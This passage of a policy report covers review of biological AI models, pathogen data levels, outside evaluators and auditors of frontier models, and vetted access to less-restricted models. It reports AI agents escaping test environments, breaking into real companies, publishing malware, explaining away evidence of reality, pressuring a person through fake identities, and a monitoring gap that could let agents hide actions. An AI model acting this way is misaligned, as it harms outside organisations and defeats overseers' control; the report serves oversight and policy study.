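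Early review suits these models better than it suits general-purpose AI. Many biological models have a specific purpose that the developer knows from the start, whereas a language model may acquire a dangerous skill that nobody intended. Some precautions also work only at this stage. A developer can easily leave out hazardous data before training, but removing what a finished model has learned is difficult, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it.

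A computer scientist who wanted to predict how a virus might escape human immunity, to help vaccine makers, would trigger the review if she could reasonably expect her model to have a dangerous capability or if she planned to train it on sensitive pathogen data. Reviewers would then score the risks, taking into account how openly she planned to release the model and whether it would do more than public ones. They would score the benefits separately, combine the two scores and recommend precautions, such as removing some of the data or giving access only to approved users. As a last resort, they could advise her not to build the model.

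The review would be voluntary at first, then compulsory for the most dangerous models if it proved useful. At a university, the principal investigator would flag the project and a review board would help assess it. Companies would set up their own boards, and public and private funders could require reviews of the work they funded. A student working without a grant might avoid a funder's requirements while still being subject to university review.

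Like the recombinant DNA rules of 1976, this arrangement relies at first on the investigator's judgement. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that investigators may keep quiet to protect their funding. A newcomer might also fail to recognise a dangerous capability. The second trigger is more reliable because checking whether a dataset is on a list takes less expertise than predicting what a model will be able to do.

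Reviewers would be hard to find because they would need to understand AI, biosecurity and national security, a combination the Johns Hopkins team describes as very scarce. The team suggests training materials, at least two independent reviewers for each case, and an anonymous register of past decisions. New reviewers could learn from the register, though it would be empty at first.

### Five levels of access to pathogen data

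*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes the list of sensitive data that such a review would need. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) classify data by what an AI model could learn from them. The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels (BSLs), but the two scales are unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a BSL-3 laboratory.

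| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls proposed |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, activity logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses from families likely to cause pandemics in animals, such as which species they infect | Verified identity, physical security keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
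| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses from families likely to infect people, such as how severe the disease is | Approval of each use, work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their natural forms | Screening before access, the closest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, researchers would use the data without taking copies. Someone who wanted BDL-3 data would prove her identity, have her project approved and send her code to run in a secure computing environment cut off from the internet. The operators would check the results before releasing them, and might refuse to release the trained model. Medical researchers already use similar systems, such as OpenSAFELY in England, to analyse patients' records, though not to train large AI models.

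Some of these environments also require users to take a course, and Bloomfield and colleagues mention biosecurity training as one possibility. Such a course would reach machine-learning researchers just before they started work with hazardous data, as a laboratory trains staff before they handle a pathogen. Most of the other controls, such as activity logs and physical keys, guard against theft and would do little to help an honest user who does not understand what her model could do.

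The rules would cover all scientists, including those at private companies, but only data created after the rules took effect. Congress would set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write precise definitions. Scientists would classify their data before collecting any, and committees would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. The first judgement would therefore come from the people producing the data, who usually know the virus better than the computer scientists who will later train models on it. If Congress were slow to act, funding agencies such as the NIH could start with their own grantees.

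Experiments offer some evidence that data matter. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 left some viral data out of training, and the resulting models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But the framework's higher levels also assume that models need laboratory measurements of how viruses behave, in addition to viral sequences. The team acknowledges that some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce. If that approach keeps improving, the framework will need revision, because many of the sequences are already public.

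### Automated screening of preprints

Other researchers have looked for hazardous information in biology papers instead of datasets. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) started with 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a website for biology preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed). They ran a keyword search for dangerous agents, laboratory techniques and policy terms, which matched 2,361 papers, and took the 1,000 most recent.

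The team used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score each paper's title and abstract from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine covered dual-use research of concern, three covered pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and five covered the amount of sensitive technical detail. The team scored every paper three times this way and flagged any that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

It flagged 232 papers, or 23.2% of those it assessed, which the keyword search had already selected. If the same rate held for all 2,361 papers from that search, about 550 would be flagged, or 1% of the original collection. The figure also depends on a low threshold. A paper meets one of the criteria just by involving a pathogen that could spread widely among people, so a harmless study of such a virus could be flagged.

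The team compared the selected biology papers with two other groups of 500 papers each. The selected papers scored 1.16 on average, compared with 0.02 for bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had rejected and 0.001 for papers from arXiv, a site used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists. These results show that the method can separate papers about pathogens from other papers, which a keyword search can also do, but not that it can tell a dangerous pathogen paper from a safe one.

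The 23.2% figure is a poor estimate of how much biology is dangerous. When a second model, gpt-oss-120b, scored the same selected papers, the average was only 0.19, about a sixth of the first model's. Sharma and colleagues also measured how far each model agreed with itself across the three rounds, using a statistic on which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67, the usual minimum for exploratory work, on eight of the 17 criteria. It did not reach 0.80, the usual standard for reliable conclusions, on any of them. The team did not have experts check the scores on a large scale, and the paper labels some criteria inconsistently.

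The method may still help choose which papers an expert should read. At the same rate, the whole collection would produce about five flagged papers a week, which a small panel could review. Automatic screening could also help newcomers, because it does not rely on them to notice a hazard. But a keyword search for pathogens' names could miss an AI model whose abstract mentions none.

The team's proposals would not be legally binding. Preprint sites could ask authors to declare sensitive content, journals could keep abstracts public while giving detailed methods only to verified researchers, and funders could require a short self-assessment. University biosafety committees could use the software to decide which projects to examine first. Declarations and self-assessments would be least useful when authors do not know what to declare.

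### Costs of control and doubts about the danger

Biologists have good reasons to resist controls on data, since public archives made much of the field possible. The Protein Data Bank, a free collection of protein structures, supplied training data for 159 of the models in Epoch's database. Bloomfield and colleagues agree that governments should be wary of restricting access. They would lift the controls on data about any pathogen causing a serious outbreak, because laboratories would then need to share results quickly.

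The proposals could also require reviews of many harmless projects. Hanke and colleagues expect reviews to cover only a small fraction of models, but their second trigger includes all data at BDL-1 and above. BDL-1 covers viruses that infect plants, so a model for protecting tomatoes would need a review. So would a general protein model trained on UniProt, a public database that includes viral proteins, unless its developer removed them. Epoch AI counted 93 models trained on UniProt. Starting reviews at BDL-3 would spare most of these developers but might miss models that learn dangerous capabilities from sequences alone.

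Many models are already beyond control because anyone can copy them. Developers have published the weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, for about 23% of the models that Epoch listed, or roughly 275. Users can sometimes restore abilities that a developer tried to leave out. The Johns Hopkins team wants reviewers to consider new models that would exceed the public ones, and reviewers would do better to concentrate on those.

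It is unclear how much these models would help an attacker. Aharony, who wants more research on their safety, accepts that they may add little to the danger if laboratory skill and equipment remain the main obstacles. General-purpose AI might also make specialised models obsolete. Experiments so far have had mixed results. The software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders failed to recognise proteins that researchers had redesigned with AI. But suppliers could update the software, and the redesigned proteins tested in the laboratory did not work well enough, according to Hanke and colleagues.

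None of these works reports an outbreak or attack in which someone used a biological AI model. The case for acting now is that the models are improving quickly and nobody can withdraw one after it is published. That justifies inexpensive, narrow checks on the models most closely connected with human pathogens, and better measurements of what those models can do, but it is a weak basis for restricting most of the field.

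### Coverage by US pathogen rules

In late 2026, US pathogen rules did not apply to most purely computational work. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that the select agent rules cover the possession, use and transfer of the agents themselves. A researcher who has only software and data therefore does not need to register. Outside those rules, federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research.

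The 2024 U.S. policy on dual-use research recommended that institutions voluntarily review computer models that directly enabled someone to design a dangerous pathogen. In July 2026, the government replaced it with a policy that does not prohibit such models, except where foreign entities of concern are involved, and that applies in full only when a scientist proposes to make the designed agent.

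The policy's definition of life-sciences research includes bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research*. Even researchers who work only on computers therefore seem to need to make the written declaration required of applicants for federal life-sciences money. The declaration could at least prompt a machine-learning researcher to ask a biologist about hazards, though it does not require any training in them.

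The White House also promised to convene a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, and another group will consider rules for privately funded research. Neither promise requires developers to do anything yet. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and others signed a letter asking Congress to require screening of online orders for synthetic DNA, Nextgov reported. Such screening could stop a dangerous design before anyone made it, even if its designer didn't know it was dangerous.

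## Outside testers and auditors of frontier models

Developers of biological AI models seldom document a risk check before release. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, do much more testing and increasingly ask outsiders to help. Some outsiders run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Others audit the company, checking whether its safeguards work and it follows its own rules. Testers often work with unreleased models that have the usual safeguards switched off.

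### Why companies and governments want outside checks

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published safety policies that commit them to measuring dangerous capabilities. A company that grades its own model has a conflict of interest, and an outside review makes the result more believable. When Anthropic wrote a report on the risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sabotaging people's work, it gave an unredacted copy to METR, a non-profit evaluator. METR (2026) published its opinion of the report with an appendix on how it did the review.

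Governments added to the demand. Britain founded what is now its AI Security Institute in 2023, and the United States set up a counterpart. Both test models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Until recently, outsiders usually received a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do damage inside the company during development. The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents began inside OpenAI during development. Apollo, which is itself an evaluator, wants outsiders to work inside the companies with the same access as employees.

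In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluators with permanent access as part of a plan to slow AI development, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match Anthropic's commitment. In November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked these agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

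### Growth in money and staff

Evaluators have raised money from government, donors and investors. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its institute. METR, which relies on donations, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a group of large donors. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers, raised $80 million from investors led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*.

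The embedded projects at OpenAI alone show how quickly the need for staff is growing. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher there from 21 July to 11 August 2026, about six person-weeks in total. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months there, or roughly 100 person-weeks. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with staff on site, and METR will run two further assessments.

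In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, including one that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of their actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose anything it removed.

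Apollo negotiated better terms, under which OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may also explain how any removal affects its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi praised the choice of assessors but argued that their limited access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI has some reason for caution, since CNA reports that AI companies fear evaluators could take their secrets to rivals.

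### The misconfigured tests of 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. It began the search on 23 July, stopped all such tests that day and had found three cases by 24 July, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems from a test environment built by Irregular.

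In the tests, models had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional target. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models took login details and data from real systems, and one published malicious software that ran on 15 real computers before the hosting site removed it.

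Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. At first it reached only two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

That first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed a set of records. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR to review, before METR had begun its investigation. The records showed a fourth break-in, from January, that had gone undetected for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

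Meta confirmed a similar case on 5 August. CNN's Hadas Gold quotes a spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models internet access. The model had exploited a weakness in another company's service. CTV News reports that Meta was investigating, and that the news site The Information had reported the breach earlier that day. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI also attributed some of its incidents to Irregular's test environment. These were separate from the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown software flaw to escape.

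Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, and Irregular told Google in late July. Google was the last to confirm, doing so on 18 September after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google had informed the three companies and federal authorities. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google had seen no need to tell the public, because the intrusions did no harm and the model stopped when it identified the systems as real.

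| Developer | When the break-ins happened | How the developer learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January, and others from April | Its own searches in July and August | 30 July; the January case in September |
| Meta | Before August | Irregular says it told developers in late July | 5 August, after a press report |
| Google | May | From Irregular in late July | 18 September, after press questions |

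Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* treats all the disclosures as one underlying issue that began with a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had given the fictional target a name that matched a real web domain, which their check missed because the domain was obscure. This explanation fits Google's account and one of Anthropic's cases, but it fits the rest less well because Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents. Woodward, a critic quoted by The Record, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident".

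Constantin (2026), *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were a problem of supplier management because they came from one badly configured environment. Four companies losing control of four models would instead have raised questions about the models' abilities. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models. By September, it had concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. Better isolation would have prevented the break-ins, but the models' behaviour made the configuration mistake more harmful.

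### Was inexperience the cause?

The people involved were not beginners by ordinary standards. Irregular specialised in this work, and Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) says that top AI laboratories trusted it to test their most advanced systems. Its clients were among the world's most experienced AI developers.

When Britain's AI Security Institute, another specialist, gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, the model created fake identities to pressure a real person into approving malicious software, according to Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). The institute gave this access deliberately, so a check for accidental connections would not have helped.

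However, experience with earlier models may have prepared the testers poorly, as with the Texas A&M scientist whose precautions suited tuberculosis but not *Brucella*. Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025, less than a year before the first known break-in. An open connection matters less when a model can do little with it, but the models in Anthropic's four cases worked for 10 to 34 hours per run, trying one route after another.

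At a Bloomberg event in November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. Bloomberg noted that he had given few technical details of what went wrong. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a new employee or a veteran configured the environment, or how many people checked it.

The evidence for weak supervision is much stronger. Anthropic acknowledged that either company could have checked the internet connections before testing, watched the runs as they happened, or reviewed the records more thoroughly. Each seems to have relied on the other for a check that neither made. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on one layer of protection, the configuration of the environment. It had spent the spring strengthening its own security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by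 other companies. It usually reviewed only a sample of test records, after the tests had finished.

Deadlines made careful checking harder. Irregular typically had 48 to 72 hours to complete a round of tests, which involved at least thousands of simulations. It estimates that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, a round of 5,000 simulations would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident, and ten such rounds would have a 99% chance. A failure this rare would be unlikely to appear in a small trial but almost certain to occur over a year of work.

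Monitoring is also unusually difficult in this field. An ordinary security system flags attacks, but a hacking test consists of attacks, so the monitor has to distinguish permitted targets from all others. Still, members of Congress had good reason to complain, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic began its search only after a competitor disclosed a break-in.

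### What the companies changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them under new conditions to which every organisation testing such models with reduced safeguards must commit. Tests must have no internet access by default, and testers must verify this before each evaluation. They must tell the model which targets are allowed, confirm that it can complete the task within those limits, and have a monitor that stops any run that exceeds them. Before starting, they should also ask the model to try to escape, under close human supervision.

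Irregular disabled the faulty test, expanded its manual reviews and created an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It plans to recheck fictional names before each run, because someone may register a matching domain after the first check. Google's head of security engineering, Heather Adkins, told the Journal that Google had also worked with Irregular to change its testing.

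Most of these changes would help veterans as much as newcomers. Anthropic's conditions are also a form of vetting, though Anthropic itself decides what testers of its model must do. That is reasonable for containing a dangerous model but would be a poor way to choose an auditor whose job was to criticise the company.

### Registers and legal duties

Legislators in two American states have proposed ways for someone other than the developer to set the terms of outside review. California's AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, centres on a public register of AI auditors. The 2025 version would require anyone conducting a legally required audit of an AI system to enrol first with the state's Government Operations Agency. The public could see information about enrolled auditors and report misconduct to the agency, which would keep the reports. The bill also included rules on auditors'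 conduct and conflicts of interest.

A register lets customers find out who an auditor is and lets regulators act on complaints. Like the FBI check for select agents, it does less to establish competence, because an auditor can fill in a form accurately without knowing how to isolate a model.

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney, the Attorney General would designate private bodies to certify AI models. An applicant would have to show that its staff were qualified and that it was independent of the AI industry. It would also have to submit a plan explaining how it would audit developers and how they would report risks and incidents to it. The Attorney General could withdraw a body's designation if it lost its independence or its methods proved inadequate. This process would test competence more directly than registration does, but the Attorney General's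 office would need enough experts to judge the applications.

That version offered developers legal protection as an incentive, since they could cite a model's certificate in their defence if someone sued over harm the model had caused. Critics worried that developers would look for the most lenient certifier. The power to withdraw a certifier's designation was meant to prevent this, though a regulator might notice lax work only after something had gone wrong.

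Illinois' SB 315 would create steadier demand by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. An annual audit could catch faults that a one-off test before release would miss, such as a company's gradual failure to read its test records. Whether it would have caught the bad connection at Irregular, an outside supplier, depends on its scope, since an auditor who examined only the developer's own computers would not have seen Irregular's environment.

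Existing duties to report incidents do not fill this gap. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, defined mainly in terms of death, injury, catastrophic risk and models that deceive their developers. The break-ins during Irregular's tests, which caused no known injuries, probably fell outside this definition. The duty also applies to developers rather than testers, although Irregular was the company that knew about several developers' cases at once. Under a rule requiring testers to report containment failures, even harmless ones, the authorities would have learned about Google's cases in July.

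### Too many new auditors, or too few independent ones

A law requiring audits can create a rush of newcomers, just as a sudden grant budget can. Suppose the law covers 12 developers and each audit takes six people four months, as Apollo's project at OpenAI did. That is enough work for 24 people full-time for a year. But if every audit is due at the same time of year, the field would need 72 auditors at once. Consultancies could meet this peak by assigning staff whose experience was in auditing accounts or ordinary software, and the developers would have little choice but to accept them. Spreading the deadlines over the year would allow 24 experienced people to do all the work.

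Inexperienced auditors could do harm in two ways. They might approve a company whose safeguards do not work, which would falsely reassure the public. If they also ran tests, they might repeat Irregular's mistake and be less able to recognise it. An auditor who only reads documents and interviews staff creates little direct danger, so a register could admit newcomers to that work fairly freely and set a higher standard for anyone who handles a model without its safeguards.

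If strict entry rules applied to every auditor and only three or four firms qualified, each would depend on a handful of developers for its income. A firm with four equal clients would lose a quarter of its revenue if one left, which gives it a strong reason to soften a report. METR avoids part of this pressure by relying on donations, but it still needs companies to give it access. Staff may also hope to work for the companies they assess, because few other employers have comparable models.

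Financial auditors have long had conflicts of interest with the companies that pay them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Both firms collapsed after Enron's accounting fraud became public. In 2002 Congress responded by creating a board to register and inspect auditors of public companies, and restricting the consulting they may do for the companies they audit. The rules reduced the conflict of interest created by consulting work, but four firms still audit most large American companies.

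Inspection is the part of that system most relevant to AI, because an inspector can repeat some of an auditor's checks instead of relying on the auditor's qualifications. But the regulator needs its own technical staff, and evaluators, AI companies and government institutes already compete for the same people. Fladgate reports that Elon Musk has suggested AI companies test one another's models. They have the skill, but a company could gain from a rival's bad result and would learn the rival's commercial secrets.

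Concentration also affects safety directly. Irregular served four of the leading developers, so its error reached all of them. But Irregular could also warn all four as soon as it knew of the fault. More suppliers would make such a widespread failure less likely, but only if the new ones did not copy the same untested setup. A newcomer could gain experience by working alongside an established firm on its first few audits, with the regulator rather than the developer choosing the pair. This would take some of the established firms' scarce time, but more people would later be able to lead an audit.

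## Restricted AI models and the vetting of their users

AI developers give outside testers models with reduced safeguards to have the models tested. Many other people, such as engineers who defend hospital networks and biologists who develop vaccines, want such models for their own work. Under vetted access, a developer gives approved users a model, or functions of a model, that the public cannot use. OpenAI and Anthropic both expanded such programmes in 2026.

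A company cannot tell from the request alone who deserves an answer. An engineer who wants to know how serious a flaw is and a thief who wants to use it may type the same question. Answering everyone helps the thief, but blocking the question frustrates the engineer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from leading models. The companies have therefore started to check who is asking.

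### One model under two sets of safeguards

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model under two names. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is available only to vetted users. When the safeguards class a request to Fable as too risky, the system passes it to one of Anthropic's Opus models, which were weaker at the time. Users can have Fable search software for security flaws but not write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Anthropic also redirects requests for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and for professional research in the life sciences.

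The group with access was smaller at first. In April, Anthropic gave an earlier Mythos model to a few organisations under the name Project Glasswing (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026). In June, it split one model into public and restricted versions for the first time.

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In August it announced two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removed the automatic screening of requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, though the model was still trained to refuse some requests. Red users got GPT-5.6-Cyber,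 a version that has extra training in specialised security tasks and refuses fewer requests for them.

In an internal test, OpenAI measured how often each model complied with requests for advanced work, such as combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of them under ordinary safeguards and 2.0% under Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber complied with 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the previous specialised model. The test did not measure whether the answers were correct or useful. Approval for Blue made little difference to these requests, but OpenAI intends Blue mainly for tasks such as analysing malicious software, which the published percentages do not cover.

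### What applicants must show

By early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offered three tiers. Individuals can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access. They must show a government photo ID, describe their security work and accept the terms, and they may have to take a live selfie. Anyone applying on behalf of an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

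Red Team Access, for people who attack systems with permission, also requires evidence of skill. An in-house team can offer its members' professional certificates, published research or a redacted report of an earlier test. It must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements come closer to checking competence than the FBI's search of criminal records does. But organisations vouch for their own security controls, including limits on outgoing network connections. A skilled firm can vouch for its controls in good faith and still misconfigure a test, as Irregular did.

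The October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists possible reasons other than a lack of skill for refusing an organisation, including the laws it operates under, the risk that someone could force it to hand over access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police.

When reviewing applications for Daybreak, OpenAI considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely. According to OpenAI's instructions, individuals must be adults with a paid plan and a physical security key for signing in. Buying OpenAI's products does not guarantee approval. In August the company described both tiers as open to approved individuals, but by the end of November only organisations could apply for the Red tier.

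Access for biology research has stricter rules about employers. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires proof of affiliation with an organisation and a research purpose that fits the organisation's mission. The terms also cover insider risk, the danger that someone with authorised access deliberately causes harm. They describe regular access reviews, a channel for reporting misconduct, and a named person who monitors use. Customers must report suspected misuse to OpenAI within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a less restricted service for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company.

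| Programme | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users each | Penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users each | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
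| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals from some general-purpose models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cybersecurity models, and fewer refusals from newer general-purpose ones |
| OpenAI, biology | Organisations | General-purpose models for approved biological research |
| Anthropic, life sciences | A first group enrolled with the US government | Mythos 5.1 for professional research |

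Approved users still face limits. Anthropic, for example, forbids extortion and mass destruction of data in all its tiers. It also requires most participants to let it keep records of their use, and may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI reserves a similar power over biology users.

Applicants rejected by Anthropic can apply again after seven days. OpenAI sometimes lets applicants retry its identity check, but its support staff cannot overrule a decision or explain the checks behind it. Neither company describes a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

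### An independent programmer

Suppose a freelance programmer maintains free software that health departments use to analyse viral genes in sewage. She wants to find and fix security flaws in the software. Later, she hopes to make it recognise mutations that could help a virus evade vaccines, to give health departments early warning. She has no employer or security qualifications, and she has never worked in a laboratory.

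She can start without applying to anyone, because Fable 5.1 will search her code for flaws. If it finds one that might let an intruder take over a computer, she will want to confirm this on her own machine, but the safeguards may stop her.

Anthropic would probably treat her well. Defense Access covers confirming flaws, and the company lists maintainers of free software among the intended users. It aims to decide such applications within two days. The application does not test whether she can keep an AI agent inside her test environment.

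The programmer could not apply for Red Team Access as an individual, even if she later earned the certificates that Anthropic accepts from members of a company's team. Registering a business might make her eligible, though it would not change her skill. A security-testing firm can offer as evidence one recent credit in its own name in the public catalogue of software flaws. Without that or a recognised accreditation, it needs at least a year of registration, two certified testers and proof of recent work.

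At OpenAI she could apply for Daybreak Blue. If she passed, she would meet fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not from the newer GPT-6.2 models. If she failed the identity check, she might never learn why. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a corporate security researcher describes applying for access for personal projects. Anthropic had approved the researcher instantly, but OpenAI's system kept refusing even though the outside identity check had succeeded. Staff replied that the programme allowed no retries or appeals, yet a colleague on the same team got in after a few tries. The applicant in *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification* reports similar replies. Both applicants suspected a technical fault, and their complaints do not show how often the system turns away sound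 applicants.

She would have more trouble with the biological half of her project. She could not complete OpenAI's biology form because it requires an organisation. At its launch in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations, and her cybersecurity approval would not lift Anthropic's biology safeguards. Anthropic lets any researcher apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project, but it limited biologists outside the restricted programme to its Opus models. She might therefore receive funding from Anthropic without access to the best model for her research.

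Her most promising option would be to ask a health department that uses her software to apply for access and include her in its team. She might also get a virologist to check her ideas that way, which she needs more than a better model.

A bacteriologist who studies plague also depends on an institution, because she may keep the bacteria only in a registered laboratory. But her university must train her and admit inspectors, whereas the AI companies rely largely on what an institution tells them about its controls. The law lists the grounds on which the government can refuse her access, and she can appeal. However, an AI company can examine every request, while nobody records everything she does at the bench. If her university applied to OpenAI's biology programme, her affiliation would be fair evidence that she understood biosafety, but little evidence of whether she could supervise an AI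 agent.

### Figures on refusals, delays and misuse

OpenAI and Anthropic do not state on their application pages how many people they have approved or refused, or how many accounts they have closed for misuse. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot calculate a refusal rate like the one the Federal Select Agent Program publishes.

The companies publish more about their safeguards. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 to interrupt users of its programming tool about 60% less often than those in Fable 5. Part of the expected drop comes from Anthropic's decision to allow searches for flaws, so the figure does not measure how much better the safeguards became at recognising harmless requests. The company also reported that its biology safeguards fired 85% less often on harmless medical and elementary questions, but it still redirected requests from professional biologists.

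Anthropic said in June that Fable 5's safeguards redirected requests in under 5% of sessions, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. That overall rate could hide frequent interruptions for a small group of users. For example, if 2% of sessions involved advanced security work and the safeguards interrupted all of those and no others, the overall rate would be only 2%.

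Anthropic aims to review Red Team applications within two weeks, but by December reviews were taking longer because of high demand. Reviewers have the most evidence to read for this tier.

In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, users who had passed the checks reported losing access to Daybreak Blue around 19 August, one of them a day after getting it. OpenAI later acknowledged on its support pages that it had removed access from some accounts because of a technical error in its verification process, and it asked their owners to apply again. The forum reports may concern the same incident.

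### Supervision through the model

Unlike the developer of a downloadable model, a company that runs a model on its own computers can give newcomers limited access, monitor their use, and widen or end that access later. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company's identity checks will not prevent all misuse, so OpenAI combines them with other safeguards.

These controls can also help honest beginners. OpenAI encourages Daybreak users of its programming tool to switch on a mode that examines risky actions before an AI agent carries them out and can block destructive ones. This provides some of the supervision a newcomer would get from an experienced colleague. But the mode is a default that users can change, and newcomers learn little from a blocked action unless someone explains why it was blocked.

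Monitoring approved users requires staff to review flagged requests. If 10,000 users each made 100 requests a day, and an automated monitor wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000, it would produce 1,000 false alarms a day. If each reviewer could check 50 a day, the company would need 20 reviewers for the false alarms alone. Doubling the number of users would require 20 more, and few people can tell a legitimate security test from an attack.

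Withdrawing a model can affect researchers who did nothing to cause the withdrawal. The technology site tbreak reports that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June after an order from the US government, and restored Fable on 1 July. Researchers who had built projects on either model lost access to it.

### Objections

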